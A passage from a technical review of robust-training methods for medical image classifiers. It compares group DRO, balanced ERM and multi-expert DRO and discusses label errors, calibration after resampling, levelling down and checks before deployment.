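The balanced baseline, however, was at a severe disadvantage. On Camelyon17, last-layer retraining used 32 images that the ERM network already classified perfectly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. The method's inventors recommend retraining on separate images, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare. Group DRO used all 800 images, updated every layer and had a tuned weight decay. Delzer and Bender did not train the whole network on balanced data with the same weight decay, which would have been the most useful comparison.

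Follicles gives some idea of how the balanced baseline does when it has more to learn from. Last-layer retraining had 93 images per group there, including some that the network still misclassified, and it did slightly better. The two accuracies are consistent with 17 and 16 correct out of 24, so the difference may be one image.

Model selection was also unreliable on Camelyon17. Each rare group had two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

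Delzer and Bender also repeated the experiment with inferred group labels. They clustered maps of what the network had relied on in each image, then assigned labels to the clusters. In the version of Camelyon17 with one rare group, the inferred labels were right for only 71% and 65% of images in the two groups of healthy tissue. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below that of the original ERM network. The worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining fell only from 60.5% to 57.5%. The wrong labels affected both training and model selection, so it isn't clear which contributed more to the drops in accuracy.

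Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than a synthetic-image method on both versions of Camelyon17. That method, which generates altered images and adds to the training set those that expose the network's mistakes, reached 45.9% and 36.2%.

### A separate output layer for each group

Ordinary group DRO trains one model for every group, which may be too restrictive if the groups need different decision rules. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, give each group its own output layer on top of a shared network. If $R_{ij}$ is the loss of group $i$'s output layer on images from group $j$, the objective is

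$$\min_{\theta} \left( \sum_i R_{ii} + \gamma \max_{\lambda} \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij} R_{ij} \right)$$

The weights $\lambda_{ij}$ sum to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part trains each output layer on its own group. The second penalises the worst pairing of output layer and group, so six groups give 36 losses instead of six. The standard version averages the predictions of all the output layers, so it doesn't need a new patient's group label.

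Jeong and colleagues tested this on eight datasets from the benchmark in *Change is Hard*, including CheXpert with patients grouped by race and sex. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CheXpert | MultiNLI | Mean of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.2% | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Resampling | 75.3% | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting | 75.7% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO | 74.5% | 76.0% | 67.4% |
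| Multi-expert DRO | 75.0% | 75.7% | 69.5% |

On CheXpert, multi-expert DRO, group DRO and simple balancing all improved on ERM by about 25 points. Reweighting did slightly better than either worst-group method. Comparing only ERM and group DRO would have made the adaptive weights seem necessary.

Multi-expert DRO has the best mean in the table, 0.8 points above reweighting. The lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, the sentence comparison task. Without it, both methods average 68.6%.

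The researchers also trained group DRO with the same number of output layers, to check whether having several output layers alone explained the gain over ordinary group DRO. This version's mean was 67.8%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the new objective.

The method's largest apparent gain on medical images is at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, where its accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 68.4% for group DRO. But the multi-expert network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, while the group DRO figure comes from earlier work, apparently without pretraining. ERM with the same pretraining reached 84.2%. The remaining gap of 3.6 points is about four standard errors over ten runs, so it is unlikely to be training noise. Still, the comparison covers only one test hospital and doesn't include a pretrained model trained on balanced data.

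### Conditions that favour adaptive weights

Group DRO can beat balanced ERM if the worst group does better with unequal weights than with equal ones and training finds suitable weights. Some conditions make this more likely, while others help both methods.

| Condition | Evidence | Which method benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The groups capture the cause of failure | Shown by experiment | Both |
| The groups differ in achievable loss for reasons other than noise | Shown by theory, only plausible for medical images | Group DRO |
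| Each group has enough examples | Some experimental support, but no clear minimum | Both, perhaps group DRO more |
| Regularisation is strong | Shown by experiment on non-medical data and supported by theory | Both |

Alloula and colleagues' comparison is still the best evidence on the choice of groups. Well-chosen groups helped both methods, and both tolerated a lot of random error in the group labels. But the collapse on Camelyon17 with inferred labels suggests that systematic errors are more harmful, and that they may hurt group DRO more than the other method.

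The main theoretical reason to prefer group DRO is that the lowest achievable loss can differ between groups, as in the earlier example with two loss curves. Giving a group extra weight helps if the disease is harder to see in that group and the network learns better features for it as a result. If the group's loss is high because its labels are wrong, the extra weight makes the model worse for other patients and may not improve it for that group.

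None of the medical studies here measured each group's achievable loss, so they don't test this explanation. It might apply to MultiNLI, where group DRO has beaten resampling in three separate comparisons. This is the most consistent evidence that adaptive weights can work better than equal ones, but it comes from a single text dataset, and nobody has established why group DRO did better there.

A developer can look for the same effect in medical images without running group DRO, by doubling the worst group's weight in balanced ERM and training again with several seeds. If that group's validation loss doesn't fall, adaptive weights probably won't help much either.

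The number of examples matters, but how many are enough varies between studies. Group DRO barely helped when the brain scans included 52 older people and helped more when they included 572. On Camelyon17, it greatly improved on ERM with only eight images in the smallest groups. Stain colour may be an unusually easy shortcut to unlearn, since the many images in the larger groups still show what cancer looks like.

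The experiments on non-medical data showed that both methods need regularisation or early stopping for their weights to keep having an effect. In both the brain scan and Camelyon17 studies, the researchers tuned the penalty for group DRO but apparently not for the balanced baseline. Part of group DRO's reported advantage could therefore come from regularisation. Checking this would require testing both methods on these images with the same range of penalties.

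## Checking labels, calibration and harm to other groups

A model with a good worst-group AUROC can still harm patients. Its test labels may be wrong, its probabilities may be far from the real risks, and its gains for one group may come with larger losses for another. A different training objective can't fix wrong labels, and it can make the other two problems worse.

### Wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 "No Finding" labels that software had given to MIMIC-CXR reports, including about 200 for each combination of sex and race. The radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of them. Agreement didn't differ significantly by sex or race, but it did by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80.

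"No Finding" means the report mentions no abnormality, so the software gets the label wrong if it misses even one. Older patients tend to have more abnormalities, which probably explains much of the age difference. The radiologist read only the text, so the audit can't reveal mistakes in the reports themselves.

Other datasets have similar problems. In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked 1,000 reports and found that 70% of the "No Finding" labels were right. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared four labelling programs across 14 labels. Three had their highest error rates in patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. The fourth, GPT-4, did worst in patients aged 60 to 80, with an error rate of 8.3%. A better program reduces these errors but doesn't remove the age difference.

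Neither balanced ERM nor group DRO can repair wrong labels, because both learn to predict the recorded label. Giving older patients more weight makes the network fit their labels more closely, including the wrong ones. Group DRO may also give a group extra weight because its labels are wrong.

Worst-group results on such labels are misleading too. Suppose a perfect model gives every healthy patient a score of 1 and every sick patient a score of 0. If a fraction $a$ of the "No Finding" labels are right and all other labels are right, the model's measured AUROC is

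$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

because a wrongly labelled patient ties with the sick patients. If $a$ is 0.75 for younger patients and 0.5 for older ones, the measured AUROCs are 0.875 and 0.75, although the model makes no mistakes in either group. A model that copied the software's errors would score 1 in both groups, so a developer would choose it over the perfect model.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences in calibration between groups when they compared predictions with the recorded "No Finding" labels, but this check doesn't reveal errors in those labels. They also compared predictions with length of hospital stay, which doesn't depend on the labelling software. At the same predicted probability, the share of long stays differed significantly between age groups. This could reflect worse labels or differences in how hospitals care for older people.

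The only reliable way to check the labels is to have experts review a sample from every group. If accuracy is near 64%, reviewing 100 labels per group gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and reviewing 400 reduces it to about 5.

Software can help choose which labels to review. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) train a model on part of the data and look for labels in the rest that differ from the model's confident predictions. They compare how often this happens in each group. Their task is outlining objects in images, but the idea comes from classification. They warn that the mismatches may be the model's errors, and that a group may have a low loss because its images are easy rather than because its labels are good.

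### How balancing distorts predicted risk

Suppose 2% of X-rays show a fracture, but a developer resamples the training data so that half of them do. The network's scores will then be much too high for ordinary patients. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence, and the last fraction measures how strongly the image points to a fracture. Balancing changes only $\pi$. At 50% prevalence the prevalence odds are 1, so the developer can correct the network's odds by multiplying them by the true prevalence odds. For a score of 0.9:

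1. The predicted odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9.
2. The true prevalence odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, and 9 × 0.0204 = 0.184.
3. The corrected risk is 0.184/1.184 = 15.5%.

| Score after balancing to 50% | Risk at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.72 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 15.5% |
| 0.98 | 50% |

When a developer balances training data by both label and group, each group's scores need their own correction. For "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, a balanced score of 0.5 means a 63% chance of no finding for a patient aged 18 to 40 and a 23% chance for one over 80. A single threshold on the uncorrected scores would apply very different standards to the two groups. The group correction is exact only if the image reveals the patient's group, or if images with the same diagnosis look alike in every group.

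The correction can also undo part of the benefit of balancing. In the earlier example, 80% of patients with a chest drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 20% of those without. Correcting for this multiplies the odds by 4 for patients with drains and by 0.25 for the others. The resulting risk estimates are accurate for that hospital, but they move patients with drains, who are already being treated, back to the top of the list. A hospital looking for untreated cases should rank the patients without drains separately.

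Evidence from clinical records suggests that balancing diagnoses often worsens calibration without improving ranking. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Depending on the resampling method, AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. These increases are large, since predicting 10% for everyone gives a Brier score of only 0.09 when 10% of patients have a disease. The study didn't balance patient groups or use images, so it provides little evidence about worst-group AUROC.

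*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the formula corrected for undersampling but not for SMOTE, which creates artificial positive cases by blending real ones. SMOTE changes what positive cases look like as well as how common they are. Synthetic medical images could cause the same problem.

### Attribute balancing and group DRO

Balancing by an attribute alone usually distorts risk less, because it leaves the prevalence within each group unchanged. In MIMIC-CXR, giving the four age bands equal weight raises the overall share of "No Finding" only from 39.7% to 40.9%. The correct probability for an image stays the same if the network can infer the patient's age from it; otherwise, the network's predictions shift towards the prevalence in the groups given more weight.

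Group DRO has no equally simple correction. When its groups combine an attribute with the diagnosis, the ratio of the positive group's weight to the negative group's weight acts as the prevalence odds. In the earlier example with a step size of 1, the two weights for patients without drains started equal, and after one step they were 0.410 for pneumothorax and 0.136 for no pneumothorax, a ratio of 3. The ratio keeps changing during training, and a network stopped early reflects a mixture of the weights used so far, so dividing by the final ratio may not give the right risk.

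Pham and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, on a Vietnamese X-ray collection. The error was 0.012 with ordinary training and 0.044 with group DRO. This result comes from only one dataset, but it is a good reason to check calibration after using group DRO.

### Recalibrating on untouched data

Recalibration works for either objective, because it only needs the finished model's scores and some data with the right mix of patients. A developer should set aside patients whom nobody has resampled or used for training or model selection, then fit

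$$\text{new log-odds} = \frac{\text{old log-odds}}{t} + b$$

The temperature $t$ corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough, and $b$ shifts all of them up or down. Many developers fit only $t$, but $t$ can't correct for prevalence. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature. In the fracture example it needs to become 0.02, which requires a shift of $\ln 0.0204 = -3.9$.

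Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested this on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. Calibration got worse as prevalence moved away from the balanced data used in development, and fitting only a temperature didn't fix it. Fitting both numbers kept the calibration error close to zero, even when one class was ten times as common as another.

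Their method needs an estimate of the disease's prevalence at the new hospital, but no labelled images from there. When fitting $t$ and $b$, they weight each class by its prevalence at the hospital divided by its prevalence in the calibration data. For 2% prevalence and balanced calibration data, the weights are 0.04 for positive cases and 1.96 for negative ones. This assumes that the disease looks the same in images from the hospital as in the calibration data, so it won't correct for changes caused by a new scanner.

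A developer can fit a separate shift for each patient group, but the result is unreliable when a group is small. With 20 positive cases, the corrected odds are uncertain by a factor of at least 1.5 in either direction. It may be safer to fit one shift for all groups and then compare predicted with observed risk in each group.

Recalibration with a positive temperature doesn't change the ranking within a group, so it preserves any improvement in that group's AUROC. But it can't correct for wrong labels. If a third of the "No Finding" labels are wrong, a model that is perfectly calibrated to them will still be much too confident that patients are healthy.

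### Levelling down

Suppose a screening model catches 90 of 100 cancers in white patients and 70 of 100 in Black patients. The developer lowers the threshold for Black patients until the model catches 80, and decides that lowering it more would cause too many false alarms. Making the model miss ten more cancers in white patients would then close the gap without helping anyone.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use a similar example to explain levelling down. They are concerned with losses for the better-served group that aren't needed to help the worse-served one, and argue that methods which enforce equality while preserving accuracy often cause them. Reversing a few uncertain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy less than closing the whole gap by improving one group.

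Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that add a penalty to balanced ERM for violating equalised odds. With a penalty of zero, each method is balanced ERM. As they increased the penalty, no group improved on any measure, except that recall sometimes rose while specificity fell. Large penalties did equalise the error rates between racial groups, but AUROC dropped and calibration got much worse, leaving every group worse off.

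A model that gives every patient the same score has no gap in error rates between groups, so a penalty that measures only such gaps can push a model towards being equally useless for everyone.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern on the CelebA celebrity photographs. Strengthening a fairness penalty narrowed the gap between men and women but lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. They then compared a range of existing fairness methods, including oversampling, and all of them lowered worst-group accuracy, so balancing isn't automatically safe either.

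Their explanation is that large networks fit the training images almost perfectly, which leaves no gap there for the penalty to correct. The gap on new images depends on how well the network generalises to each group, and a penalty calculated on training images can't measure that. This explains the results on photographs better than those on X-rays, because Zhang and colleagues stopped training early.

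Newer penalties may do less damage. Kurian and colleagues use one that compares the lowest-scoring positive cases in the worst group with the highest-scoring negatives, and makes a similar comparison for false positives. Giving everyone the same score doesn't avoid this penalty. On MIMIC-CXR, the penalty halved their measure of inequality from 0.254 to 0.127, while overall AUROC fell by 0.007. They don't report AUROC for each group, so we can't rule out some levelling down.

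### When helping one group costs another

Unlike these penalties, group DRO does not reward making a better-served group worse. But it can still produce a model that performs much worse on the other groups for a tiny gain in the worst one.

Zietlow and colleagues' own method, which adds synthetic photographs for whichever group is doing worst, shows that there can be a real trade-off, in which the people served worst gain but some others lose. With groups defined by gender and label, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

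Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a loss for one group if it is necessary to improve another. They propose a minimum standard, such as a minimum recall, that a model must meet for every group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst group's error rather than by the gap between groups. Both positions can justify some loss for better-served patients, since the patients with the least accurate diagnoses have the most to gain.

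The argument against prioritizing the worst-served group is that a small group's gain may come with many more errors in other groups, where a missed cancer is just as harmful. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for using the most accurate risk estimates available and applying the same risk threshold to everyone. Zhang and colleagues say their results agree with this, because the most accurate model is likely to come from ERM or balanced ERM. They add that some gaps exist because a diagnosis is harder in one group, and that forcing equality in such cases could leave everyone worse off.

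Much of this disagreement is about how many extra errors in one group are acceptable to prevent one error in another. In the table of invented models at the start, going from ordinary ERM to balanced ERM added 1.4 errors in the large group for each one it removed in the small group. Going from balanced ERM to group DRO added 18 for each one removed. The first trade is easy to defend if the small group has been badly served, but the second is very hard to defend unless errors in the small group are much more serious. A minimum standard would also favor balanced ERM here. If no group may have an error rate above 25%, balanced ERM meets the standard with the fewest errors.

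A hospital that knows each patient's age may be able to improve results for one age group without worsening them for the other, by using one model for younger patients and another for older ones. It would have to validate both models, and many people would object to choosing a model by race.

### Missed diagnoses at the threshold

The decision threshold can affect missed diagnoses more than the training objective does. Pham and colleagues tested this on 78,946 images from MIMIC-CXR, using the 13 rarest of 40 labels. The model missed 85.9% of positive cases with ordinary training and 88.8% with group DRO. Lowering the thresholds for these labels reduced the rates to 77.3% and 80.6%.

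Most cases were still missed, and the extra detections came with more alerts. For a model that gave more weight to rare findings in small groups, lower thresholds raised rare-finding alerts from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alerts the radiologists can review.

Models that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, instead of from disease labels, also miss disease more often in some groups than in others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested one on 48 findings in the Spanish PadChest collection. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, but only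 163 images showed one, so the youngest group may have had very few.

A gap between groups in missed diagnoses doesn't by itself show that a model is biased. If a disease is more common in one group, a well-calibrated model will usually give that group higher scores, and a shared threshold will catch a larger share of its cases. The gap still matters to patients whose disease is missed, so a hospital should know about it before deciding whether to accept it.

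### Checks before deployment

1. Ask radiologists to review a sample of positive and negative labels from every group in the test set, using the images as well as the reports. Correct the labels before comparing models, and if one group's labels are much worse, don't treat its AUROC as comparable with the others.
2. Recalibrate with the prevalence expected at the hospital, then plot predicted against observed risk for each group.
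3. Choose the threshold after recalibrating. If missing a disease is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the model should flag patients whose risk is above 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on development data didn't carry over to a different prevalence, so each hospital needs to check its own.
4. For each group, report missed diagnoses per 100 sick patients and false alarms per 100 healthy ones, with the number of cases behind each figure. A model that misses 45% of cases would still catch all of a group's five positive cases about one time in 20.
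5. Compare these figures with those for ordinary ERM at the same total number of alerts. If any group does worse, write down how many extra errors it has, how many errors the change prevents elsewhere, and who decided that this was acceptable.
6. Run the model on new patients without showing its results to the doctors treating them. Repeat the checks on those patients, and again whenever the scanner, the patient mix or the labelling software changes.
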